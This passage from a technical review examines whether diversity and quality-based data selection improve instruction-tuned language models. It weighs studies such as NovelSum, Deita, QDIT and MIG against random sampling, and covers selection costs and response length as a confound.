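In all these experiments, researchers counted instructions or varied them by hand. To find out which computed measures predict the quality of a chat model, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on 53 training sets of 10,000 examples each. Most came from a pool of about 396,000 examples from WizardLM, ShareGPT and UltraChat, a set of synthetic conversations. The researchers chose the examples at random or with methods meant to increase diversity. GPT-4 judged the models on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, and the researchers put the two scores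 on a common scale and added them. They repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and 25 sets.

The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the combined score. Each figure is the average of an ordinary (Pearson) correlation and a rank correlation.

| Measure | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Cluster entropy | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Radius | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Cluster inertia | 0.83 | 0.76 |
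| Mean pairwise distance (Euclidean) | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Vendi score (order 0.5) | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Facility location | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Mean pairwise distance (cosine) | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Log-determinant distance | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Type-token ratio | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| vocd-D | −0.30 | −0.31 |

Radius is the typical spread of the embeddings along each dimension, cluster inertia is the sum of squared distances between examples and their cluster centres, and vocd-D is a type-token ratio corrected for length. Neither vocabulary measure predicted performance.

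Every older measure based on embeddings predicted performance less well with Qwen, and facility location lost nearly all its predictive power. One reason is that the best Qwen model was trained on data selected by K-Center-Greedy, which repeatedly adds the example farthest from those already chosen. Its sets contained many unusual examples and represented the common parts of the pool poorly, so they had the lowest facility location scores.

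NovelSum, the measure that Yang and colleagues designed, is a modified sum of the distances between examples:

$$\text{NovelSum} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\left(\frac{1}{r_{ij}}\right)^{\alpha}\sigma_j^{\,\beta}\,d_{ij}, \qquad \sigma_j = \frac{1}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} d(j, N_k(j))}$$

Here *d*ᵢⱼ is the cosine distance between examples *i* and *j*, and *r*ᵢⱼ is the rank of *j* among the neighbours of *i*, so the nearest has rank 1. *N*ₖ(*j*) is the *k*-th nearest neighbour of *j* in the whole pool. The main experiments used α = 1, β = 0.5 and *K* = 10.

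The ranks give near neighbours more weight. An example's distance to its nearest neighbour counts in full, its distance to the second nearest counts half, and its distance to the hundredth counts one hundredth. A near-copy therefore lowers the score noticeably.

The factor σ adjusts for density. Suppose one example is in a crowded region, such as maths, where its ten nearest neighbours are each 0.1 away, and another is in a sparse region, where they are each 0.4 away. Then σ is 1 for the first and 0.25 for the second, and with β = 0.5 the factors become 1 and 0.5. The same distance counts twice as much in the crowded region because small differences in meaning may matter more there.

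### What the 0.97 depends on

NovelSum's correlation depends heavily on its settings. In the LLaMA experiment, removing the density adjustment lowered it from 0.97 to 0.91, and removing the extra weight on near neighbours lowered it to 0.55. Without either, the formula is the sum of cosine distances, whose correlation was 0.76. So adjusting for density lowered the correlation unless near neighbours also got extra weight. Changing α to 2 gave 0.81, and changing β to 1 gave 0.76. The settings may suit these particular runs, so the 0.90 for Qwen is a more cautious estimate.

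The choice of training sets also made a high correlation easier to achieve. Yang and colleagues deliberately included sets of 10,000 examples made by repeating between 1 and 5,000 different ones. These sets account for 10 of the 25 Qwen runs and 24 of the LLaMA runs. (The paper gives the LLaMA total as 53 without the runs that used NovelSelect, its own selection method, but its appendix lists 50 without them and 53 with them.) Each model made three passes over its data, so the model with the most repetitive set trained on a single example 30,000 times. A measure can achieve much of its correlation by giving low scores to such sets, which developers could identify as bad without it.

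The experiments also included one set each from Alpaca and Dolly, the latter written by a software company's employees. Yang and colleagues assumed that these sources were close to the pool in average quality, but the Qwen results make this doubtful. A set of 100 examples from the pool, each repeated 100 times, had a combined score of −0.43, compared with −0.49 for 10,000 different examples from Dolly and −0.38 for 10,000 from Alpaca. If thousands of extra examples brought no clear benefit, Dolly and Alpaca probably did worse for reasons other than a lack of diversity.

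A fairer comparison leaves out both the duplicated sets and the single sources. The paper gives scores for five methods, including random selection, that chose 10,000 different examples from the whole pool. Across their average results, NovelSum's Pearson correlation with performance works out at 0.79 for LLaMA and 0.78 for Qwen, compared with −0.07 and 0.81 for mean pairwise cosine distance. NovelSum is the more consistent of the two, but with only five points, unrelated quantities would correlate as strongly as 0.79 about one time in ten. The study is good evidence that very repetitive sets are harmful, but much weaker evidence that NovelSum can rank the sets a developer would realistically choose between.

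Both benchmarks also depend on GPT-4's judgment. If models trained on the more diverse sets learned a style that GPT-4 prefers, both scores would rise without the models becoming more accurate. Yang and colleagues did not test tasks such as information extraction and creative writing, and they note that other kinds of diversity may matter for those tasks.

### Topics, tags and tokens

*From Macro to Micro*, presented at AAAI 2026, avoids some of these problems. Li, Li and colleagues collected 117,000 instructions from Alpaca, ShareGPT, Dolly and LIMA and discarded the original responses. A single teacher model, Llama-3.1-70B-Nemotron, wrote all the new ones, so differences between teachers can't explain the results. They built sets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 examples and trained hundreds of models, mostly from Llama-2-7B.

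The study varied diversity at three levels: topics, tags and tokens. For topics, it grouped texts into about 2,000 clusters by their embeddings and drew examples from few or many clusters. For tags, it used about 5,000 groups of labels written by a language model, much as InsTag does. For tokens, it varied how many different tokens a set contained, counting only those that appeared between 10 and 500 times in the data. This excluded very common tokens, such as "the", and very rare ones, such as names and typing errors. It applied each method to the instructions and responses separately.

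On AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, another benchmark of user requests, a judge compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on 10,000 random examples. A score of 50 means the two were equally good. The table gives the estimated change in score from the least to the most diverse set each method could produce.

| What varied | 10,000 examples | 20,000 examples | 30,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
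| Topics of instructions | +2.4 | +1.7 | +1.5 |
| Tags of instructions | +4.9 | +3.8 | +2.1 |
| Tokens in instructions | −5.5 | −2.8 | −1.8 |
| Topics of responses | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Tags of responses | +3.6 | +1.7 | +2.0 |
| Tokens in responses | +5.4 | +6.7 | +10.1 |

Variety in the responses' tokens helped most, and its effect grew with the size of the training set. Li and colleagues attribute this to SFT computing the loss only on the response, which means varied responses give the model more varied targets. For topics and tags, varying the instructions helped more than varying the responses in nearly every case. Varying the tokens in the instructions lowered the score, perhaps because differently worded instructions can make the same request.

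The rows aren't strictly comparable, because each method has its own lowest and highest diversity. Going from few topics to many may be a smaller change than going from few tokens to many. Still, topic diversity, which is closest to what most embedding measures capture, never had an effect of more than 2.4 points. Across all the sets of 10,000, the average distance between instruction embeddings had a correlation of only 0.11 with the score, and the average distance between response embeddings had one of −0.44. This is far from the 0.76 that Yang and colleagues found for mean cosine distance, but close to their LLaMA result when the duplicated sets and single sources are excluded.

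Li and colleagues counted distinct tokens across the whole training set, while the type-token ratio in the NovelSum study is calculated for each text separately. This difference may explain why Li and colleagues found a benefit from varied tokens while the NovelSum study found negative correlations for vocabulary measures.

It isn't clear why varied tokens help. When Li and colleagues counted whole words instead of tokens, the clear relationship with the score disappeared, which is odd if the benefit comes from a wider range of meanings. Response length may also explain the benefit, since longer responses contain more different tokens. Average length correlated with the score at 0.73, higher than any diversity measure they tested. But when they kept responses to around 500 tokens, more varied sets still produced better models.

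The model that judged the main experiments had also written the training responses, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own. The extended version of *From Macro to Micro* (2025) reports similar trends with GPT-4o and another model as judges. Varying the tokens in the responses also raised scores on MMLU and LiveBench, benchmarks with objective answers that need no judge. These checks cover only the method that worked best, so the evidence for the smaller effects of topics and tags still depends on the original judge.

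### Where diversity helps

The evidence is strongest for tasks that differ from those in the training set. Models trained on more varied instructions were better at applying new string and algebraic rules and at playing Sokoban with unfamiliar commands, all tasks where a program could check the answers. Earlier research with large collections of tasks written as instructions, such as Google's FLAN, found the same benefit for ordinary language tasks. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) treats this benefit as established.

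Diversity helps less on tasks like those in the training set. In experiments with synthetic data, Jung and colleagues found that a varied set of 10,000 maths problems often beat a less varied set of 100,000 on unfamiliar benchmarks. On test questions from the two benchmarks that the synthetic problems were based on, size mattered more. Very low diversity still hurt performance there, but increasing it beyond a moderate level didn't reliably help.

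Jung and colleagues also tested whether increasing diversity improves a model. Their method, Prismatic Synthesis, groups existing problems by their gradients, generates new ones, and keeps only those that fall into the smallest groups. With ordinary generation, the trained model stopped improving at between 50,000 and 100,000 problems. Writing problems for many different personas gave better results below 5,000 problems but ended up at about the same level. With Prismatic Synthesis, performance was still improving beyond 100,000 problems, which suggests that a model can keep improving for longer when the problems vary in what they teach and not only in their stories.

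More diverse training sets improve average chat quality. This effect is well supported but usually modest. Heavy repetition clearly makes a model worse, and sets with more topics or tags produce slightly better models. Most of this evidence comes from LLM judges, and different measures give conflicting results about which of two reasonable sets is better.

Diversity alone did not help models solve harder Sokoban puzzles, and adding too many general examples cancelled out its benefit for coding. Whether diversity helps models meet explicit constraints is uncertain, because the large gain on IFEval came from adding data that was both more varied and more like the test. None of these experiments measured whether more diverse training data makes a model refuse harmful requests more reliably or make fewer false statements in open-ended answers. The fine-tuned models had no more than about 8 billion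 parameters, except for one with 70 billion, on which Li and colleagues tested only the variety of response tokens.

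## Does selecting data for quality and diversity beat random sampling?

Developers usually train on only part of a large data pool. The simplest way to choose that part is at random, which takes almost no computation. Most other methods give each example a quality score and then limit how much the chosen examples repeat one another. The papers that introduce these methods usually report that the methods beat random sampling, but independent tests on larger pools mostly find little or no advantage, except when the selection targets a particular skill.

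### Quality scores alone

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of every response in Alpaca from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 of 52,002 examples that scored at least 4.5. With GPT-4 as the judge, LLaMA models trained on these examples beat models trained on all of Alpaca and models trained on about 9,000 random examples. On 160 prompts, human judges preferred the larger model trained on the selected examples 63 times, preferred its full-data counterpart 33 times, and called the rest ties.

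The advantage over random sampling was much smaller on standard benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 38.8% on MMLU, compared with 36.9% for the random set, and solved one more HumanEval problem. Training on all of Alpaca gave 40.9% on MMLU, so the discarded examples had some value. Alpaca is also easy to filter for quality, because an older model wrote its responses and many are wrong or irrelevant.

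### Deita: score first, then skip near-copies

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, describe Deita, which scores the complexity of an instruction and the quality of its response. To build the complexity scorer, they had ChatGPT rewrite the instructions from 2,000 Alpaca examples five times each, making them more complex each time. ChatGPT then scored all six versions of each instruction together, because it tended to give similar scores to examples it saw one at a time. They then trained a smaller model to predict these scores. They built the quality scorer the same way, but had ChatGPT rewrite the responses to be more helpful, relevant, deep, creative and detailed.

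Deita multiplies the two scores, sorts the pool by the result and works down the list. It adds an example only if its embedding isn't too similar to that of any example it has already chosen. (The paper states the rule as a distance below 0.9. That would let in duplicates, so it presumably means a similarity below 0.9.)

Deita selected 6,000 examples from a pool of 300,000. A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on them scored 6.46 on MT-Bench, compared with 5.84 for one trained on 6,000 random examples. AlpaGasus's selection method, which had beaten random sampling on the lower-quality Alpaca dataset, did worse than random sampling on this pool, with a score of 5.61. However, Liu and colleagues applied it to only 50,000 of the examples to save money.

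On this pool, the complexity score, the quality score and the similarity filter each added about 0.4 points when used alone. On a poorer pool, the quality score added 0.74, possibly because there were more bad responses to remove. The filter added 0.34 there, but the evidence for that gain is weak. The random baseline for the poorer pool is 4.34 in this comparison and 4.93 in the others, so two random samples may differ by more than the filter's effect.

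### QDIT: diversity as part of the score

Deita's filter removes near-copies, but it doesn't look for parts of the pool that the selection has missed. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning*, put diversity into the score itself. Their method, QDIT, values a candidate example *a* by what it would add to the set *A* chosen so far:

$$f(a \mid A) = (1-\alpha)\, d(a \mid A) + \alpha\, q(a)$$

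Here *q*(*a*) is the quality score, and *d*(*a* | *A*) is how much *a* would raise the set's facility location score, which measures how well the set represents the pool. α sets the balance between the two. QDIT adds the example with the highest value, recalculates the values of the rest, and repeats. With α = 1, it selects on quality alone, as AlpaGasus does.

Suppose the quality and coverage terms both run from 0 to 1 and the set already has plenty of recipes. Another recipe has a quality of 0.9 but adds only 0.02 to coverage, while the first tax question has a quality of 0.7 and adds 0.5. The recipe scores higher when α = 0.9 (0.81 against 0.68), but the tax question scores slightly higher when α = 0.7 (0.640 against 0.636).

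Bukharin and colleagues selected between 1,000 and 10,000 examples from each of five pools and trained LLaMA-7B on them. An LLM judge compared each model with one trained on all of Alpaca. Selecting on quality alone raised the resulting score by an average of 6.4% over random sampling, and QDIT raised it by another 4.2%.

Bukharin and colleagues' main finding is that QDIT improves a model's worst answers. They scored each model's answers with a reward model, which is trained to predict human preferences, and averaged the lowest 10%. QDIT raised this average by 5.2% over quality-only selection, and raised the judge's score on the hardest tenth of prompts by 6.3%. The best answers changed little. The researchers suggest that a more diverse training set prepares the model for a wider range of instructions, so it fails on fewer of them.

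They also report that quality-only selection did worse than random sampling on the hardest prompts for two of the five pools, but one of those drops, from 1.057 to 1.052, is too small to mean much. By the reward model's scores, quality-only selection improved the worst answers on all five pools. The evidence that diversity helps in the worst case is therefore stronger than the evidence that selecting on quality hurts. The reward scores may overstate how well both methods did, because a reward model also supplied the quality scores for four of the pools.

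### MIG: a graph of topics

Comparing every example with every other is slow for large pools. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MIG* (a different team from AlpaGasus's), use topic tags instead. Their method builds a graph in which each tag is a node and links tags with similar meanings, such as "story write" and "fiction write". Each example adds its quality score to its own tags, and some of that score spreads to linked tags. If *x*ₖ is the total on tag *k*, the value of a set *D* is

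$$E(D) = \sum_k x_k^{\,0.8}$$

The exponent gives each tag diminishing returns. Ignoring the links, the first example with a quality score of 10 adds 6.3 to the value of its tag, the second adds 4.7 and the tenth adds 3.2. MIG picks the example that adds the most, so an example on a well-covered topic needs a much higher quality score to be chosen over one on a topic with little coverage.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B trained on 50,000 examples selected from Tülu 3, an open SFT collection of 939,000. The knowledge and skills column averages six benchmarks, including IFEval, and the chat column averages three that use an LLM judge.

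| Training set | Overall | Knowledge and skills | Chat | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 53.6 | 68.8 | 38.4 | 67.1 |
| Random | 51.8 | 64.3 | 39.4 | 61.0 |
| Deita | 52.8 | 66.2 | 39.5 | 64.3 |
| QDIT | 53.1 | 65.2 | 41.0 | 57.3 |
| MIG | 55.3 | 67.6 | 43.0 | 65.1 |

MIG also beat random sampling with Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, by 3.2 and 2.5 points overall. However, the random baseline is a single draw, and the team chose MIG's settings by comparing scores on the same benchmarks. Without spreading scores between linked tags, MIG scored 52.6, below QDIT and less than a point above random sampling. The full pool was still better for knowledge and skills.

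### What the quality scores leave out

None of these methods scores instruction compliance separately. AlpaGasus rates accuracy. Deita's quality scorer combines helpfulness, relevance, depth, creativity and detail, and MIG uses Deita's scores. QDIT uses AlpaGasus's ratings for Alpaca and a reward model for other data pools. Deita's scorer might even score a response higher for breaking a word limit, since it was trained to reward added detail.

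This may be why selection helps less reliably on IFEval. QDIT also used Deita's scores in the MIG experiments, and on IFEval it scored 3.7 points below random sampling with Llama and 7.2 points below with each of the other two models. Similarly, models trained on a full dataset had beaten those trained on any selected tenth of it on IFEval. Developers who want a model to respect constraints probably need a separate compliance check, and have to watch what it removes.

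Suppose a pool contains 900 simple examples and 100 with several constraints. The responses comply in 95% of the simple examples but only 40% of the others, because there are more requirements to break. A perfectly accurate compliance filter would have this effect:

| | In the pool | Share of pool | Kept | Share of kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 900 | 90% | 855 | 95.5% |
| Several constraints | 100 | 10% | 40 | 4.5% |

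Every example left after filtering follows its instructions, but the share with several constraints has fallen by more than half. Models seem to need such examples to learn to follow constraints precisely, so the filter could weaken the skill the developer wanted to improve. A diversity score based on topics might not reflect this loss, because a request has a similar embedding with or without a word limit.

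One remedy is to ask the teacher model for more responses to the harder instructions. If each attempt independently has a 40% chance of complying, five attempts will produce at least one compliant response for about 92 of the 100 instructions, which restores their share to 9.7%. In practice, the teacher will fail to follow some instructions every time, and a developer may have to rewrite them or use a better teacher.

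AlpaGasus lost coverage of coding in this way. Its filter removed 82% of Alpaca overall but 88% of the 718 coding examples, leaving 85 instead of the 127 that would have remained at the overall rate. On a test of 29 skills, the filtered model did at least as well as the full-data model on 22, but it did worse on code generation, which the *AlpaGasus* paper attributes to the missing examples. The filtered model showed no such weakness on HumanEval, so the damage was probably small.

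### Independent tests

In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested six selection methods on OpenHermes 2.5, which has over a million mostly synthetic examples, and on about 440,000 real English ChatGPT conversations from WildChat. Four of the methods, including IFD, score each example's quality or usefulness, and the other two aim for diversity. The study left out methods that need an outside LLM to score the data, because of the expense. The researchers used each method to select 10,000 examples, then compared models trained on those selections with models trained on five random draws of the same size.

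The table counts the results, using the average benchmark score for each combination of method, pool and model (Llama-3-8B or Qwen2-7B).

| | Above all five random draws | Within their range | Below all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four quality methods (16 results) | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Two diversity methods (8 results) | 4 | 3 | 1 |

A method no better than chance would beat all five random draws about one time in six. The quality methods did so less often than that and the diversity methods more often, but the diversity methods never beat the best draw by more than a point. Xia and colleagues also found no method significantly better than random sampling, but their tests treat scores on different benchmarks as one sample, so they would probably miss even a fairly large advantage.

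Picking the examples whose responses were hardest for the model to predict was the worst of the four quality methods on OpenHermes but the best on WildChat. When Xia and colleagues divided OpenHermes into clusters and took the highest-scoring examples from each, this method's average rose from 47.6% to 52.5% with Llama and from 54.0% to 57.2% with Qwen. Its main problem on OpenHermes was probably that it chose too narrow a range of examples. Clustering made little difference to most of the other results and worsened a few.

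In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) tested four selection methods, including some that rely on outside scorers. They used AlpaGasus, Deita, an IFD method called Cherry, and a rule that takes the longest responses to select up to 10,000 examples from four datasets, then trained LLaMA-7B on the selections. Only Deita consistently beat random sampling on AlpacaEval. Cherry was the best method on the Dolly dataset when selecting 5,000 examples and the worst when selecting 10,000, so a small trial wouldn't have helped a developer choose. Results also differed between benchmarks. With the largest selections, methods that did better on AlpacaEval tended, if anything, to do worse on IFEval.

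Diddee and Ippolito also drew random sets from the examples that no method had selected. Models trained on these leftovers usually did worse than all the others. The methods seem to find useful examples, but an ordinary random sample contains enough of them to be competitive.

A more recent result supports the same conclusion. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) predicted in advance that training on the 15,607 examples with the best-structured reasoning would beat training on a random 15,607 by more than two points. The selected examples gave a score of 69.5 and the random ones 69.0, a difference well within the noise. Training on all 62,562 examples also gave 69.5.

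### What selection costs

Diddee and Ippolito compared the cost of selecting data with the cost of training on all of it, in US dollars, for LLaMA-7B on rented hardware.

| Dataset | AlpaGasus | Deita | Cherry | Training on the full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly (15,000 examples) | 3.70 | 9.98 | 32.07 | 5.20 |
| Alpaca (52,000) | 12.66 | 33.80 | 111.15 | 15.60 |
| FLAN subset (88,000) | 21.46 | 57.20 | 188.20 | 28.60 |
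| Evol (about 200,000) | 50 | 130 | 427 | 216 |

Cherry always cost more than training on the full set, and Deita did for three of the four datasets. The comparison puts selection at a disadvantage, though, because a 7-billion-parameter model is cheap to train. Training a model ten times as large costs roughly ten times as much, but AlpaGasus and Deita can still score the data for the same price. Developers can also reuse the scores for later models.

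Some methods become impractical on large pools. One diversity method that Xia and colleagues tested took five to seven days on eight high-end GPUs, even after they simplified it to fit in memory. They abandoned another method that would have needed more than 2,000 hours on 40 GPUs. *MIG* reports that Deita and QDIT each took over 180 times as long as MIG to select 50,000 examples, although these times appear to exclude tagging and scoring the pool.

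A rough calculation shows how good a selection has to be. Running a model on a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. Suppose a model scores all *N* examples in a pool once and then trains for *E* passes on the *n* it selects. If the examples are of similar length, this takes less computation than training on a larger random set of *n*′ examples only when

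$$n' - n > \frac{N}{3E}$$

Scoring a pool of a million examples takes about as much computation as training on 111,000 examples for three passes. Selecting 10,000 examples therefore saves computation only if they are as good as more than about 121,000 random ones. Scoring with a model a tenth of the size lowers that threshold to about 21,000. Even when selection saves no computation, it can be worthwhile if it produces a better model than any amount of random data would.

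### Coverage or difficulty?

In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) offer an explanation for random sampling's success. They tested five scores that favour difficult examples, using Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on three sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. Perplexity is high when a model assigns the response a low probability. Confidence is the average probability of the correct response during training, and variability is how much that probability changes. Variance of gradients measures how much an example's gradients change during training. Pointwise V-usable information compares a model fine-tuned with the questions to one fine-tuned without them, much as IFD compares two losses.

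Random sampling matched or beat most of these scores. To find out why, Pandia and colleagues clustered the embeddings of all the training examples. They then compared *P*(*j*), the share of the full data in cluster *j*, with *Q*(*j*), the share of the selected examples in that cluster, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j P(j)\log\frac{P(j)}{M(j)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j Q(j)\log\frac{Q(j)}{M(j)}, \qquad M(j) = \frac{P(j)+Q(j)}{2}$$

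The divergence is 0 when the selection has the same cluster proportions as the full data, and it reaches its maximum of log 2 (about 0.69) when the two share no clusters. Random samples always had the lowest divergence. Across methods and selection sizes, the rank correlation between divergence and accuracy ranged from −0.71 to −0.90, depending on the model and question set.

These correlations probably overstate the importance of coverage because they combine selections of 1% to 75% of the data. A larger selection is usually both closer to the full data and better for training simply because it is larger. Pandia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown cause and effect.

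The divergence can also stay low when a small group is lost. If the simple and multi-constraint examples in the earlier filter formed two clusters, cutting the multi-constraint examples from 10% to 4.5% of the data would produce a divergence of only 0.006. Removing them entirely would raise it to 0.036.

Pandia and colleagues then built a selection method based on coverage alone. It divides the data into as many clusters as there are examples to select and picks one example at random from each cluster. On the three question sets, it did about as well as random sampling. They also tried it on 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, which covers many more subjects, and trained OLMo 2 7B on the selections.

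| Share selected | MMLU, coverage | MMLU, random | HumanEval, coverage | HumanEval, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61.6 | 60.9 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| 5% | 62.6 | 61.2 | 31.8 | 36.5 |
| 10% | 62.7 | 61.6 | 34.9 | 31.1 |
| 15% | 62.1 | 61.9 | 39.6 | 36.4 |
| 25% | 62.6 | 61.7 | 40.2 | 37.5 |

Training on all 50,000 examples gave 62.2 on MMLU and 45.9 on HumanEval. With 5% of the data, the coverage method slightly beat the full set on MMLU but scored 4.7 points below random sampling on HumanEval. It led on HumanEval from 10% upwards. However, random sampling's HumanEval score fell by more than five points when the data doubled from 5% to 10%, so gaps of this size may be noise. MMLU is a poor test of selection because its scores hardly depended on the training data. The results mildly favour the coverage method on a varied pool, though none of the selections came close to the full set on code.

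### When random sampling is already diverse

A random sample tends to have the same proportions as its pool. If 10% of a pool is about cooking, a random 1,000 examples will usually include between 80 and 120 about cooking. Random sampling therefore covers the common topics without measuring anything, and a method that optimises coverage has little left to improve. When Bukharin and colleagues used QDIT to select 3,000 Alpaca examples for diversity alone, the instructions contained 1,347 different pairs of main verb and object, such as "write" and "story", compared with 1,308 in a random 3,000.

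A small random sample can miss rare topics. A topic that makes up 0.1% of the pool has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 1,000 examples, but almost no chance of being absent from one of 10,000. Random sampling also copies any imbalance in the pool, so if most of the pool comes from one source, most of the sample will too.

In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used such a pool, with 5.8 million examples mostly from two large collections. When they drew from each source as equally as the sources' sizes allowed, the AlpacaEval score of a model trained on 10,000 examples rose from 15.1 to 29.0. Its score on a reading test fell from 83.6 to 78.0, and the average over seven tests barely changed. Balancing the sources is easy, but the best balance depends on what the developer wants the model to do.

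Several methods did worse as the pool grew. Selecting 10,000 examples by IFD gave an average score of 38.7 with a pool of 200,000 and 35.8 with the full 5.8 million, both below random sampling. Selecting 10,000 examples takes the top 5% of the smaller pool but the top 0.2% of the larger one. If the most extreme IFD scores belong to odd or broken examples, more of them will be selected from a larger pool.

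### Selecting for a known need

The best method in the same study, RDS+, selects data for a specific task instead of trying to measure general quality. A developer provides between ten and a few hundred sample questions for the task, and RDS+ uses the model that will be trained to compute embeddings and select the examples most similar to those questions. When it selected 10,000 examples separately for each task, RDS+ averaged 46.4 from the small pool and 50.5 from the large one, compared with 42.2 and 41.1 for balanced random sampling. A bigger pool helps this method because it contains more examples close to the target.

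The sample questions resemble the test, so RDS+ uses information that random sampling does not. Using it is reasonable if the developer knows what users will ask. It is less clear how far the advantage extends to other targeted methods. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) points out that studies of these methods use different embeddings, similarity measures, pools and budgets, so their results are hard to compare.

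A developer can also select data to address the model's own mistakes. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, did this for the final stage of SFT on a 16-billion-parameter model. The model answered held-out questions, and an LLM judge compared its answers with reference answers. For each mistake, the judge described what had gone wrong and what training data would help. A larger model combined these descriptions into weighted search queries, and each query retrieved a share of the new training examples by embedding similarity. The team used this process for only part of the maths and code data. They selected the rest of that data, and all the data for other subjects, by uniform random sampling.

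With 512,000 examples each, targeted selection averaged 74.4 over eleven benchmarks and uniform sampling averaged 72.9, a gain of 1.5 points. The largest improvement was 4.8 points on IFEval, which is surprising because the selection targeted only weaknesses in maths and code. Perhaps the retrieved examples happened to contain more requirements, or perhaps part of the gain is luck, since each method was run only once. Without IFEval, the average gain is 1.2 points. The overall gain is modest, but uniform sampling was a strong baseline because the team had already assembled the pool with care.

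### When selection is worth its cost

Selection is most likely to be worthwhile when the pool contains many bad responses, as Alpaca does, or when the developer wants to improve a specific skill. It is also more worthwhile for a large model, or when several training runs can share the same scores. Ivison and colleagues found that RDS+ beat random sampling with the same total computation only when it selected hundreds of thousands of examples, because at that scale training takes much more computation than scoring.

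For a small model and a reasonably clean pool, a random sample balanced by source is usually the better choice. If the pool is small enough, training on all of it may be even better, especially for teaching the model to follow constraints. In tests by Xia and colleagues, models trained on a full pool nearly always scored higher on IFEval than those trained on 10,000 random examples.

Anyone who uses a selection method needs to compare it with several random samples. Two random sets of 10,000 examples from OpenHermes differed by as much as 2.4 points in average score, which is more than the gains reported for many selection methods.

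## Do length, style or the choice of model explain the gains?

A training set chosen for compliance or diversity usually differs from the rest of its pool in other ways, such as how long the responses are, which model wrote them, and how well they suit the model being trained. If one of these differences affects the test score, the score can rise even when compliance or diversity has no effect.

Suppose that compliance makes no difference to the trained model, but 80% of the compliant responses in a pool are long and only 20% of the others are. A model trained on either group gives long answers in the same proportion as its training set contains them. An LLM judge prefers a long answer to a baseline model's answer 60% of the time, and a short one 40% of the time.

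| Training set | Long answers | Short answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant responses | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56% |
| Non-compliant responses | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 40% = 44% |

Compliance appears to add 12 points, but the whole gap comes from length and would vanish if both sets had the same share of long responses. Length can also hide a real benefit when most of the constraints are word limits, because the compliant responses are then shorter and a judge that favours long answers will underrate the model trained on them.

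Real judges can respond to length even more strongly. Before AlpacaEval corrected for length, telling a model to be detailed instead of concise changed its win rate far more than selecting data usually does.

### Choosing the longest responses

In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) selected training examples by response length alone. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses and compared it with a model trained on LIMA's 1,000 hand-picked examples. GPT-4 preferred the long-response model's answers 46.3% of the time and the LIMA model's 28.3%. The long-response model also beat models trained on all of Alpaca and on the 1,000 examples that ChatGPT rated highest. Selecting by length gave very different examples from selecting by rating, since most of the 1,000 longest were rated 3.5, below the 4.5 cutoff used in AlpaGasus.

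The researchers tested whether the long-response model won only because the judge favored longer answers. The LIMA model's answers were about as long, so length doesn't explain the long-response model's win over it. The researchers also forced the models trained on Alpaca and AlpaGasus data to write at least 150 tokens, and the long-response model still won. That test is weak, because a model forced to write past its natural stopping point will probably pad its answer. In a better test with Mistral-7B, they adjusted the prompts so that the full-Alpaca model averaged 197 tokens and the long-response model 184, and the long-response model won again. In a separate study with Llama-2-7B, people asked to ignore length preferred the long-response model to the full-Alpaca one in 71.0% of 425 comparisons.

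The advantage is smaller on other benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2.0, Llama-2-7B scored 3.16% when trained on the long responses and 2.74% when trained on either LIMA or the full Alpaca dataset. Llama-2-13B scored lower with the long responses (4.80%) than with LIMA (5.64%). Having GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite the 1,000 long responses to improve their style, structure and detail nearly doubled the Llama-2-7B model's score, to 6.00%, while its answers became slightly shorter. So length is a strong baseline that any selection method should have to beat, but how the responses were written seems to have mattered more.

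### Four metrics at equal cost

Choosing the longest responses gives a model more text to learn from, even when the number of examples is fixed. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, compared sets with equal numbers of tokens instead. Their study, from October 2026, scored each example on its total length, on how rare the response's words are, on the similarity of the prompt's and response's embeddings, and on the response ratio:

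$$\text{response ratio} = \frac{\text{tokens in the response}}{\text{tokens in the prompt}}$$

The ratio is high when a request to write a positive restaurant review is paired with a full review, and very low when a long review and a request to label its sentiment are paired with the answer "positive".

For each metric, the researchers sorted the examples by score, split them into three bins of about equal token count, and fine-tuned a separate model on each bin. They did this with two models (Qwen3.5-9B-Base and Llama-3.1-8B) and two large collections of language tasks (Natural Instructions and FLAN), for a total of 48 training runs. They measured each fine-tuned model's perplexity (lower is better) on held-out examples. Claude Sonnet 5 also graded the models' answers to 100 held-out prompts, with instructions not to reward length unless the task required it.

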